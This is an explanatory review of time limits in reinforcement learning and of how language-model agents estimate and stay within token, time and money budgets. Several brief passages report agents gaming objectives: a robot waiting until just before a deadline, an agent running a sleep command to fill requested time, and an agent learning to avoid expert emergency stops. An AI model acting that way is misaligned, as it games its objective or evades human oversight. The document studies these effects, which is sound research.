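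Another task had no natural end. A ball had to push a cube to a target. Each time the cube reached the target, the agent earned a reward of 1 and the target moved to a new random place. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping reached far more targets than standard PPO. A likely reason is that standard PPO gives no credit for ending an episode in a good position for the next target, whereas bootstrapping includes the value of that position.

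The correction also explained why Zhang and Sutton had found that a large experience-replay buffer, which stores past steps for the algorithm to sample at random and learn from, could badly slow learning. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the slowdown on one of the same tasks, a grid with a penalty of 1 per step and a limit of 200 steps, averaging over thirty runs. When they bootstrapped at time-outs, learning was much faster and the size of the buffer made almost no difference. The states in which time-outs occur change as the agent improves, so a buffer that records time-outs as real endings keeps supplying endings from states where the current agent would never run out of time.

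Partial-episode bootstrapping depends on a reliable value estimate for the state at the cut-off. If every episode starts in the same place and ends soon afterwards, the agent may never explore the states beyond the cut-off, leaving it little experience on which to base that estimate. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states.

The software can also supply the wrong state. Many simulators reset as soon as an episode ends, so the next observation belongs to a new episode. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), on training legged robots, recommends storing the state from just before the reset and recalculating its value each time the algorithm samples that step, because a value saved at the cut-off would become outdated as the critic and the policy changed.

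### How much the correction matters

Later studies disagree about the size of the effect. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once, resetting each one when it fell or after 20 seconds. The critic could learn to predict falls from the observations but not time-outs, because the observations didn't include the time. Bootstrapping at time-outs raised the total reward by about 10–20%.

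For *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five control tasks while varying over fifty design choices. One of these, how the algorithm handled time limits, seemed not to affect performance. They attributed this to the limit being as long as 1,000 steps and advised that long limits need no special handling.

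The length of the limit can't be the whole explanation, because the robots in *Learning to Walk in Minutes* acted about fifty times a second and so also had episodes of around 1,000 steps. The share of episodes that reach the limit may matter more, though neither study tested this. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained each agent for only one or two million steps and favoured settings that led to fast learning, so in the tasks where a robot can fall, many episodes may have ended before the limit. Their result is evidence only about how to handle cut-offs, not about giving agents a clock, which they did not vary in this experiment.

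*An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) reports a related test on a simulated lunar lander. PPO judges each action by averaging estimates that look different numbers of steps ahead, and the usual weights assume that the steps go on forever. Adjusting the weights for a fixed limit of 1,000 steps made little difference, but adjusting them for the step on which each episode actually ended made learning substantially faster. A lander that touches down early is often close to the end of its episode but far from the time limit, so the fixed limit gave the algorithm little useful information.

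Researchers nonetheless increasingly treat the distinction between time limits and true endings as basic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it the most consequential implementation detail in the field, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the findings of Andrychowicz and colleagues. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits, but not at true endings, as standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience.

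### Separate flags for the two endings

An algorithm can handle the two endings differently only if the environment reports which one occurred. The old "done" flag in Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, didn't distinguish them. A separate field gave the cause of the ending, but many users didn't know about it. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022, only one of the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a well-known version of Q-learning, handled time-outs correctly.

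Version 0.26 of Gym replaced the "done" flag with two flags, "terminated" and "truncated", and Gymnasium kept them. The developers rejected several designs that would have let old programs run unchanged, because those programs would have kept making the same mistake without warning. Under the new design, old code stops working, so its owner has to look at it. The Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* corrects the target by replacing "done" with "terminated", which changes r + (1 − done)γV(s′) to r + (1 − terminated)γV(s′).

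If a task has a real deadline, the developer also has to report a termination when the deadline arrives and give the agent the time. Gymnasium's standard time-limit component reports a truncation instead, so an algorithm that follows the guide will bootstrap past the deadline as if the task continued. Another Gymnasium component adds the current step number to the observation. As with any elapsed-time signal, this is enough only if the limit stays the same.

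Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) show in *Gymnasium* that an agent learns different behaviour depending on whether the end of an episode is flagged as a termination or a truncation. In their example, a racing car has to complete a set number of laps. If the finish counts as a termination, the car can cross the line so fast that it would crash just afterwards, because nothing after the line affects its return. If the finish counts as a truncation, the agent learns to drive as if the race continued, so it takes the end of the last lap more slowly and safely.

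How the end of an episode is flagged can even override the rewards. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert can halt an agent with an emergency stop. When these stops were marked as terminations, the agent learned to avoid them above all else and its success rate collapsed, even though the added reward for being stopped was always zero. A termination removes all the reward the agent could have earned later, which is a heavy penalty in itself. The paper therefore marks the stops as truncations. By the same logic, labelling a training time-out as a termination penalises whatever the agent was doing when time ran out.

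### Policies tied to their training limit

The diving Hopper's policy is excellent for a 300-step task but useless for a robot that has to keep going. If the simulation continued after step 300, the robot would hit the ground and the episode would end. The training did not fail, because the agent maximised the return over 300 steps. The designer would have needed a different objective to get a robot that stays on its feet.

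A policy can also depend on its training limit without having a clock, because every reset frees an agent that has got stuck. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that short cut-offs can make a problem too easy and skew the results. If an agent sometimes walks into a corner and can't get out, a cut-off after 100 steps returns it to the start, but in deployment, with no reset, it would stay there.

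Changing the time limit can cause errors even in an agent that has a clock. Suppose a Hopper trained with 300 steps starts its dive with 15 steps left, which is 5% of the episode. A developer then uses it in a 1,000-step task and rescales the clock to run over the same range. The clock now reaches the 5% mark with 50 steps left, and the robot dives 35 steps too soon. Giving the agent a plain count of the steps left would avoid this error, but the policy would receive counts above 300, which never occurred in training.

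Training with varied time limits is the natural way to prepare an agent for limits that vary, but the learning algorithm may also need to change. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) derives formulas for improving a policy when episode length is random, and reports that using them speeds up learning and improves results.

### A robot with a real deadline

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, moved a time-aware policy from simulation to a real four-legged robot. The robot had to reach a target one to five metres away by a set time. It earned its main reward only during the last second of a six-second episode, so it could choose its own path and pace. The policy observed the target's position, and both the policy and the critic received the time left. Because this made the episode's end predictable,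 the team removed the bootstrapping they had used in their earlier walking experiments, and training became more stable.

When the reward period was too short, the robot learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment, similar to the Hopper's dive. On the real robot, where no reset follows, this would have caused a crash. Making the period long enough forced the robot to stop at the target in a stable position.

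The robot also learned to wait and then run for the target just before the deadline. This was the best policy because walking brought small penalties for effort, and discounting made later penalties count for less. To counter this, the team added a penalty for standing nearly still more than half a metre from the target. An agent with a clock may exploit any such gap between the stated objective and what its designers want, because the clock shows exactly how long it can wait.

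Robots trained this way crossed gaps of up to 1.2 metres with a 95% success rate. Robots that earned reward for being near the target throughout the episode reached 0.65 metres, and robots trained to hold a given speed reached 0.15 metres. The methods differed in their rewards as well as their inputs, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the time input.

The robot had trained only on six-second episodes, but the team needed it to walk continuously for a test of energy use. They kept the target three metres ahead of it and held the time input constant, and the robot kept walking. With a large value it used a slow, safe gait, and with a smaller one it went faster. A time-aware policy can therefore work on a task without a deadline if the developer fixes the time input, and the chosen value then controls the robot's speed. An error in the signal would also change how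 much risk the robot takes.

More recent work has given robots deadlines set by outside events. *Spatiotemporal Agility* (2026) trains a four-legged robot to intercept moving objects, with the time to impact included in its observations. Earlier controllers could direct a robot to a position but had no explicit objective for arriving at the right moment. A step counter would not be enough, because the deadline depends on the object's motion and the robot has to estimate it from what it sees.

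### Learning a separate value for each horizon

A neural network that receives the time as one of many inputs may not learn to use it correctly. In *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019) instead built the time into the learning method. Their algorithm keeps a separate value estimate V_h for each horizon h, from one step to a maximum of H. The target for V_h(s) is r + γV_{h−1}(s′), and V_0 is always 0. The algorithm works like backward induction but learns from experience, so it doesn't need to be given the transition probabilities.

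As in Harada's method, one observed step can update the estimates for every horizon. Using fixed horizons also makes learning more stable. Ordinary bootstrapping adjusts an estimate towards a target that contains the same estimate, so errors can compound until the values grow without limit. With fixed horizons, the one-step estimate depends only on observed rewards. Once it has settled, the two-step estimate has a steady target, and so on up to H. De Asis and colleagues proved that their method converges under certain conditions and found it competitive with Q-learning in experiments.

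The method is useful even for tasks without a deadline, because a long enough horizon approximates an infinite one. It also gives the agent more detailed predictions. Without discounting, the value for ten steps minus the value for nine is the reward the agent should expect on the tenth step.

The drawback is the amount of computation, since the basic version makes H updates on every step. When the policy is fixed, the algorithm can reduce this by adding up n rewards at a time and learning only every nth horizon, which takes n − 1 + H/n operations. For H = 100 and n = 10, that is 19 operations instead of 100. The saving is harder to obtain when the agent is also trying to improve its policy, because the best action can differ from one horizon to the next, so the algorithm needs the horizons it would otherwise skip.

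### Giving the time only to the critic

A designer can give the time to the critic but not to the policy, because the critic is needed only during training. The critic can then learn that a state is worth less near the time limit, while the policy remains stationary and works on a machine that has no clock.

*Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016) contains an early example of time as an input. Several of the algorithms it compares evaluate actions against a baseline, a simple prediction of the return. The baseline's inputs include the step number t divided by 100, along with its square and cube. These terms let the prediction follow a curve over the episode, so the algorithm is less likely to attribute a low return to an action when the real cause is that little time was left.

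This arrangement can't produce a dive or any other behaviour that depends on the time, unless the policy can infer the time from its observations. It may suit a task where the limit is real but the best policy barely changes with it, as in the three-step gridworld.

The theory is less settled when the agent observes only part of the state. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) considers a critic that receives the full state and the time while the policy receives only observations. Without the time, the value of a state may not be well defined, because the policy's next action depends on what it has observed so far, which varies with how long the episode has lasted. Adding the time addresses this problem, but the paper leaves open whether the resulting estimates are correct on average. It also notes that a separate time input makes it harder for the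 critic to generalize from one time step to others.

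## Can a language-model agent estimate its own remaining budget?

Language-model agents can usually work out how much of their budget they have used if their input includes a counter or a clock. They are much worse at predicting how much more a task will need, and they often notice too late that they can't finish within the budget.

Knowing how much budget remains and judging whether it is enough are separate abilities. Suppose an agent fixing a software bug has used 50,000 of its 200,000 tokens. A budget tracker, which writes the used and remaining budget into the agent's input, can show that 150,000 are left. The agent must still judge whether that is enough, and whether its approach will ever pass the tests. The simulated robots could learn from thousands of practice episodes what they could do in the time left, but a language-model agent often has to make that judgment on a task it is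 meeting for the first time.

### Asking for an estimate at every turn

Lin and colleagues designed BAGEN to test the two abilities that a counter doesn't supply. They first let an agent work without a budget constraint and recorded the run. Then they replayed the recording to the same model, one turn at a time. After every turn but the last, the model received the history so far, the total budget and a summary of what it had used, so it never had to count its own spending. It had to reply with either a range for the amount still needed or the word "impossible".

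| Environment | Task | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto targets in a grid puzzle, where a bad push can be irreversible | 2,500 tokens |
| Search-R1 | Answer questions that need several searches | 3,500 tokens |
| SWE-bench | Fix reported problems in real software projects | Tokens, with a separate limit for each set of runs |
| Warehouse | Manage a supplier's stock and cash for about five months | Money, weeks and storage space |

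The five models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Qwen3-235B. Each produced 64 runs on SWE-bench and 128 in each of the other environments. Warehouse has no natural pass mark, so Lin and colleagues paired each recorded run with a cash target and a set of limits, chosen so that half the runs met them.

If a run succeeded and the true amount still needed was R, a range from L to H scored 1 − (H − L)/R, provided that it contained R and was narrower than R. Every other answer scored zero. For example, if the agent needed 1,000 more tokens, a range of 900 to 1,100 scored 0.8, and 600 to 1,400 scored 0.2. Ranges of 500 to 1,500 and 600 to 950 both scored zero, the first because it is 1,000 tokens wide and the second because it excludes 1,000. The same width lowers the score more as the run nears its end. When the agent needs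 only 200 more tokens, a range 200 tokens wide scores zero even if it contains the true amount.

### Predicting how much more the task needs

Lin and colleagues report that wrong ranges were more often too low (optimistic) than too high (cautious) in all 20 combinations of model and environment, at every stage of the run. Within an environment, the weaker models were more optimistic. The share of ranges that contained the true amount varied from 0% for Qwen3-235B on Search-R1 to 50% for Gemini on Warehouse.

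A model that is good at a task isn't necessarily good at estimating what the task will take. On Search-R1, Opus answered more questions correctly than Sonnet (75.8% against 71.1%), but Sonnet's ranges were correct more often (36.5% against 23.1%). Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between the two abilities, but they give that number for three different pairs of measures. Recalculated from their results, the correlation between task success and the share of correct ranges is about 0.44. Nearly all of that correlation comes from Qwen3-235B, which did worst on the tasks and usually estimated ranges poorly too. Among the other four models, the correlation is close to zero.

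Coding agents make similar errors before they start work. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to predict their own token use on 500 SWE-bench problems, letting each model inspect the code and run commands first. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and all eight models guessed too low. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on predicting as on the task, while GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much on predicting as on the task.

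Input tokens were generally harder to predict than output tokens, and they dominate the total because the agent's software resends the conversation with every call to the model. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for combining two consecutive stretches of a run. If the first stretch adds g tokens to the context and the second contains n calls, the second uses an extra n × g input tokens. An agent that reads a 5,000-token file with 20 calls left adds 100,000 input tokens to its total, compared with 10,000 if it has 2 calls left. To predict the total, the agent has to know both how much it will read and how many calls it will make afterwards, and an error in one multiplies an error in the other.

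Some of the variation in token use can't be predicted from the task alone. When Bai and colleagues ran the same agent on the same problem four times, the longest run typically used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Human experts' difficulty ratings predicted token use only weakly. About 7% of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

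A separate program can often estimate the remaining budget better than the model, especially once the run is under way. Ouyang and colleagues trained a small forecaster on recorded runs and compared it with other methods, including asking the model. The models' ranges, which should have contained the true total 90% of the time, did so 53% of the time at the start of a task and 77% during it. The forecaster's ranges contained it 82% and 91% of the time. Before a task began, the forecaster's average error was slightly larger than that of the best competing method, but after each call it was 28% smaller. The forecaster needs records of similar work. On an unfamiliar type of task, its mid-run errors were 47% larger than the model's own, and they became 15% smaller than the model's only after it had trained on 20 examples.

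Models' internal activations may contain more information about remaining length than their outputs show. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe (a weighted sum of a model's activations) to predict how many tokens remained in a single answer. Before the model wrote its first token, the probe's error on ordinary text tasks was 57–88% of the error from always guessing the median length. When one model wrote "Wait" and began to reconsider, the probe's estimate rose by 73 tokens on average. These results don't show that a model could state the number if asked. The length of an agent's run also depends on future tool results, so a probe can't fully predict it from the model's activations.

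### Recognising that a task can't be finished

In BAGEN, Lin and colleagues found that on runs that eventually failed, the models still answered with a range instead of "impossible" more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used. This share fell sharply only in the last 20% of the run, when there was little budget left to save.

The first judgement was often close to worthless. Lin and colleagues scored these yes-or-no judgements with a measure that gives equal weight to feasible and impossible cases. On an evenly split set, a model that always gives the same answer scores 33.3%, which is what Opus and Sonnet scored on the first turn of Warehouse. Over all turns, Opus scored 63% and Sonnet 65%. But more evidence didn't always help. On SWE-bench, Qwen3-235B scored 48% on the first turn and 35% over the whole run.

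Other tests have found the same overconfidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested overestimated its chance of success, and that several became more overconfident as they worked through a multi-step task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents that judged a finished solution were less well calibrated than agents that predicted the outcome before starting. An agent that has just produced a plausible solution may take that plausibility as evidence that the solution works.

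The agent's expressed uncertainty is also a poor early warning of failure. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tracked several uncertainty measures through long runs and found that they clearly separated failures from successes only near the end. Agents often drop one line of search and start another, so uncertainty halfway through a run may be a weak sign of failure. The model's activations may again contain more information than its text. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) predicted failure from a model's activations after the first round of interaction, much earlier than methods that use only the agent's visible behaviour.

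An agent can fail because its budget is too small or because it would never have found the answer. BAGEN uses "impossible" for both cases. The difference matters to whoever funds the run, because a larger budget would let the agent succeed only in the first case.

### Stopping early

Even a late warning can save tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each run the first time the model answered "impossible" would have saved between 28% (Opus) and 64% (GPT-5.2) of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered task success by 1.6–4.2 percentage points.

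The averages combine very different results from individual environments. Of the 562 false alarms, in which a model wrongly answered "impossible", 545 were on Warehouse, which also had the largest savings. SWE-bench had no false alarms, and its savings ranged from 7% to 51%. On Search-R1, most runs were so short that three of the five models saved nothing.

The published false-alarm rates, 2.2–6.6% overall, probably understate the risk of stopping a run early, because they are rates per answer and a single false alarm ends the run. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of being a false alarm, a run with ten answers would have a 40% chance of ending early. The Warehouse rates also appear to count answers from all 128 runs, although only 64 could succeed, so the rate on those 64 may be about twice the published one.

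Asking has a cost as well, which the 28–64% leaves out. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, give the condition for early stopping to pay. Let g be the share of running costs it saves, m the cost of monitoring as a share of running costs, and r the share of successful runs it stops by mistake. The cost per solved task changes by a factor of

(1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

which is below 1 only if g is greater than m + r. In one of their tests, Claude Opus 5 watched coding runs by another Claude model and was the best of all the monitors at telling failures from successes. It saved 16% of the running costs, but its own fees came to 45% and it stopped 4% of the successful runs. The factor is 1.35, so each solved task cost 35% more than it would have with no monitor.

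Liang and colleagues instead trained small models on the outcomes of past runs. On SWE-bench Verified, their main monitor kept 99% of one agent's successes and cut the cost per solved task by 4.5%. On a harder set of problems it cut the cost by 24% for the same agent, but lost 28% of the successes, even though they had set its threshold to lose at most 5% on earlier runs. Runs in the harder set were longer, which gave the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. A developer who needs as many tasks solved as possible might reject that trade.

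### Training a model to estimate

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these estimates on a simpler version of Sokoban. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate correct answers, followed by reinforcement learning. The first stage raised the accuracy of its yes-or-no judgements from 25.5% to about 90%. Guessing would score 50% on the evenly split test, which suggests that many of the model's original answers weren't in a usable format. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the ability.

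Ranges were harder to learn. The untrained model's ranges contained the true amount 10.5% of the time. Training it to give ranges 1,000 tokens either side of the answer raised this to about 90%, but such a range covers most of a 2,500-token budget. At the best compromise, after both stages, the ranges contained the true amount 47% of the time, and their midpoints were typically off by 28%. The same method reached 57% on Search-R1, 79% for costs on Warehouse, and 0% on SWE-bench.

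The skill barely carried over to other tasks. Models trained on one task kept 17–36% of their reward on another. A model trained on Search-R1 earned a reward of 0.090 on Sokoban, less than the 0.100 it would have earned by always answering "impossible".

Reinforcement learning without the supervised stage failed. A tight, correct range earned a reward of up to 1.8, and a correct "impossible" earned 0.2. In two runs, the model ended up answering "impossible" to every question, and in a third it gave single numbers instead of ranges. A likely reason is that the untrained model so rarely gave a correct range that only "impossible" earned a reward reliably.

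In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent in this way on recorded runs. Its confidence was then higher on a successful run than on a failed one 68–85% of the time, up from about half before training. In live runs, the agent could tell from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such an agent could decline a task that is too hard for it, but would struggle to decide when to abandon an attempt and start again.

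### What recorded runs leave out

BAGEN's agents never acted on their estimates. An agent that expects to need 4,000 tokens but has 2,000 left might skip a check or write a shorter answer, and so finish within its budget. Its estimate would then be too high, but useful because it led the agent to use fewer tokens. Lin and colleagues used recorded runs because making an estimate uses tokens, which would have been mixed in with the tokens used for the task. They leave estimation during a live run to future work.

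A recording also shows only one of the ways a run could have continued. Suppose that from a given point, half of an agent's attempts would need 500 more tokens and half would need 2,000. A range of 400 to 2,100 covers both outcomes, but it scores 0 if the recorded run is short and 0.15 if it is long. A model that always guessed 1,900 to 2,100 would average 0.45. The score therefore favors a narrow range around one outcome over a range that covers both, so a low score can reflect real uncertainty as well as poor judgement.

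The models also used little or no extra reasoning and were limited to 800 tokens per response, so the results may not reflect what they could do with more reasoning.

### Sensing elapsed time

A model's generation speed depends on hardware and traffic it can't observe. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models how many seconds a task would take them and then timed them. GPT-5 typically overestimated by a factor of six and GPT-4o by a factor of nearly four. The estimates of two smaller open models did not correlate significantly with the actual times. GPT-5 seemed to judge by how hard a task sounded. In 11 pairs chosen so that the harder-sounding task finished first, it correctly picked the slower task only twice. Estimates made after the tasks were no more reliable. GPT-4o estimated 30 seconds for some agent tasks that had run for ten minutes.

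Newer agents do better, largely because they can look up the time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks from 18 benchmarks. They asked each agent to forecast how long a task would take, say afterwards how long it had taken, and work for a requested time. The table gives the typical factor by which each agent was wrong, where 1 is perfect.

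| Agent | Forecasting | Recalling, with time cues removed | Working for a requested time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.9 | about 2.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.6 | about 2.6 | 2.9 |

The middle column shows how much the agents depend on outside evidence. When its session record was intact, Sol's recall was off by a factor of only 1.07. Many agents searched the record for the timestamps and tool-call durations it contained. When the researchers removed these cues, Sol's error grew to a factor of 5.4, mostly on short questions that left little other evidence.

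Most time forecasts were too long, while the token forecasts were too low. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, but the actual medians were 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. An agent can underestimate how much text it will reread and still overestimate the minutes, because it works much faster than the people whose working times appear in its training data.

Astra was the best at working for a requested time despite its poor forecasts, because an agent doesn't need to predict anything as long as it checks a clock. On one question, Fable had 75 seconds, but it thought for ten minutes before it first looked at the clock and answered after fifteen. Its running time depended mostly on the task. When the requested time was 16 times longer, Fable worked only 1.9 times longer, while Astra worked 12 times longer. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also point out that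 in tests for *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, agents with timestamps in their input still misjudged whether their information was out of date.

An agent can also work for the requested time without using it to improve its result. Of the 158 Astra runs whose records the researchers could classify, 74 went back over earlier work and 14 appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command. On nearly two thirds of tasks, Astra scored the same with the longest requested time as with the shortest.

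## How can a reasoning model be kept to a token budget?

The most reliable way to keep a reasoning model to a token budget is to have the surrounding software stop the reasoning at the limit. Stating the limit in the prompt is easier but often fails, because models are poor at counting their own tokens. Training makes a stated limit more effective, and reminders during the reasoning appear to help further. However, a forced stop may interrupt a calculation that the model could have shortened if it had been given the limit.

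A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. When it works without tools, its budget covers only the text it generates. Researchers compare methods by adherence, which is how well the length of the reasoning matches the budget, and by accuracy at a given length. They need both measures because a model that always answered immediately would never exceed its budget but would get many answers wrong.

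### A limit stated once in the prompt

*Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added a token limit to a standard prompt, as in "Let's think step by step and use less than 50 tokens". In the paper's main example, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had to add up the hours someone spent on activities over a week. It used 258 tokens with no limit, 86 with a limit of 50, and 157 with a limit of 10. All three answers were right, whereas an answer with no reasoning was wrong.

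They call this rebound "token elasticity" and saw it repeatedly as they lowered the token limit for college-level maths questions. They attribute it to the model ignoring a limit it can't meet and returning to its usual style. A developer who wants the shortest output should therefore not set the lowest possible limit.

Han and colleagues find a good limit for a question by measuring the length of the model's answer with no limit, then asking for half that length. They keep halving the request as long as the answer stays right and the actual output keeps getting shorter. This search requires knowing the right answer, so it works only on practice questions. For new questions, their method, TALE, asks the model to estimate the fewest tokens it needs and puts that estimate in the prompt as the limit.

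On six sets of maths questions, TALE reduced GPT-4o-mini's average output from 461 tokens to 149, while accuracy fell from 83.8% to 81.0%. Accuracy fell more on harder questions, dropping from 78% to 70% on college-level ones, but rose from 81.4% to 84.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With TALE, OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, lost less than one point of accuracy on the college-level questions and used 42% fewer tokens.

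Han and colleagues also used the outputs from their search to train a small Llama model to answer briefly without a token limit in its prompt. On GSM8K, its output fell from 242 tokens to 140 and its accuracy rose slightly. However, users can't ask this model for a particular length.

TALE shows that stating a limit can shorten the output, but the model may still exceed the limit. The successful example above used 72% more tokens than the prompt allowed. Reasoning models often don't follow the requested length. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition for high-school students. The model reasoned for about 8,000 tokens whatever the prompt requested. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on GSM8K problems when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024. Accuracy on these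 easy problems was the same at every requested length.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of limit on a 32-billion-parameter model they had trained to reason. When the prompt stated a token limit, the model stayed within it in two of five test runs. They conclude that the model can't reliably count tokens, even after being trained to do so. They then limited the number of reasoning steps, each about 100 tokens long, which should be easier to count. When the step limit was lower, the model wrote longer steps, so the total number of tokens barely changed. Telling the model to think for a long time made it reason for longer, but a developer can't set the exact amount this way.

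### Training a model to reach a stated length

A model can learn from experience how much reasoning fits into a given number of tokens. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 40,000 maths problems. They ended each prompt with an instruction to think for N tokens, where N was a random number from 100 to 4,000. If the model wrote n tokens, its reward was

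(1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |N − n|

A right answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7, while a wrong answer of exactly the requested length earns 0. The right answer scores lower than that wrong one only if it misses the target by more than about 3,300 tokens.

This reward also penalises a model for finishing early, so it teaches the model to fill 3,600 tokens even when a problem needs 500. For users who want a maximum instead, Aggarwal and Welleck trained the model further with a different reward. A wrong answer scores 0, and a right answer that uses exactly the limit scores 0.5. Shorter right answers score more and longer ones score less, within a range of 0 to 1. If the score changes by the same 0.0003 per token, a right answer that takes 1,500 tokens under a limit of 512 still scores about 0.2. Aggarwal and Welleck chose a gradual penalty because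 the training algorithm learns little from a sudden drop to zero.

On maths problems, the average length of the exact-length version's responses was within about 3% of the target. Long and short responses cancel out in that average. The root-mean-square error, which includes misses in both directions, was 18%, or 180 tokens for a target of 1,000. A developer with a hard cap would therefore need to request less than the cap. Another 500 training steps reduced the root-mean-square error to 10% but slightly lowered accuracy on long responses. On general-knowledge questions, which were unlike the training problems, even the average length was off by 41%.

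One of their examples shows how a short target can lead to mistakes. The problem required adding 104,976 and 186,624. With a target of 512 tokens, the model got 391,600 instead of 291,600 and gave a wrong answer. With a target of 3,600, it got both the sum and the answer right. Across many problems, words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token responses as in 512-token ones.

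At 512 and 1,024 tokens, the trained models scored 20–25 percentage points higher than the original model when software cut off its reasoning at the same lengths. Some of that gap may come from practice at short reasoning in general. The original model had trained with up to 24,000 tokens of context, so a cutoff at 512 would stop it near the start of its usual reasoning. Aggarwal and Welleck trained a version with a 4,000-token context and no stated lengths, but did not apply the cutoffs to it.

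### Reminders during the reasoning

Even after training, a model that receives its limit only at the start has to count its own tokens. In *BudgetThinker*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had software do the counting and insert a special marker into the model's text after each eighth of the budget, or every 500 tokens for a budget of 4,000. The prompt gives the total and each marker gives the fraction remaining, so together they show how many tokens are left.

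A model can't interpret the markers without training, so Wen and colleagues trained theirs in two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate about 41,000 worked solutions. They set each solution's budget by rounding its length up to the next multiple of 50 tokens, then inserted the markers accordingly. Because a solution usually ended slightly before its budget did, the model learned to stop when it had finished instead of padding its answer.

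The second stage was reinforcement learning on 14,000 maths problems, with budgets of 6,000 tokens, then 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000, followed by a mixture of all four. A right answer was worth 0.7, correct formatting 0.15 and a good length up to 0.15. For a response of n tokens under a budget of B, the length part was 0.15 times

1 − γ((B − n)/B)², or 0 if that is negative

where γ is 1 for responses within the budget and 16 for longer ones. The length reward reaches zero when a response is 25% over. However, a response that is 10% over scores 0.84 on this formula, while one that uses only half the budget scores 0.75. The training therefore treats the budget as a target, with small overruns costing less than large savings. That would be the wrong preference for a developer whose software fails any response that goes over.

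The table shows how often the 1.5-billion-parameter version finished within its budget on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, after each training stage.

| Budgets used in training so far | Finished within 2,000 tokens | Within 4,000 | Within 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 47.0% | 67.8% | 85.6% |
| 6,000 and 4,000 | 62.8% | 78.6% | 93.8% |
| 6,000, 4,000 and 3,000 | 66.4% | 84.6% | 95.4% |
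| All four, down to 2,000 | 86.8% | 95.4% | 98.6% |
| All four, then mixed | 79.8% | 95.4% | 97.2% |

The markers were present at every stage, so most of the improvement at 2,000 tokens came from training with small budgets. The finished model still exceeded that budget on one problem in five, so Wen and colleagues' software cut off its reasoning at the limit and prompted it for a final answer.

With the same cuts applied to every model, BudgetThinker scored on average 4.2 points higher than the original models on MATH-500 and another competition set. It scored 5.7 points higher than ThinkPrune, which uses reinforcement learning to shorten reasoning but has no markers. On AIME problems, which need longer reasoning, it did about as well as both.

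To test the reminders themselves, Wen and colleagues compared four versions of the small model on MATH-500: one with no markers, one with a marker every 50 tokens, one with a marker every 250 tokens, and one with the usual marker at each eighth of the budget. The last version was the most accurate. During training, the gap between actual and requested length also shrank faster and more steadily with markers than without. This is the most direct evidence that running reminders work better than a limit stated once, though it comes from one small model on one set of problems.

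Markers every 250 tokens worked better than markers every 50, which Wen and colleagues take as a sign that sparse reminders disturb the reasoning less. The number of different markers may also explain the result, since the model had fewer chances to learn what each one meant when there were more of them. For budgets of up to 10,000 tokens, the 50-token version needed 200 different markers and the 250-token version needed 40, compared with eight for the version that used fractions.

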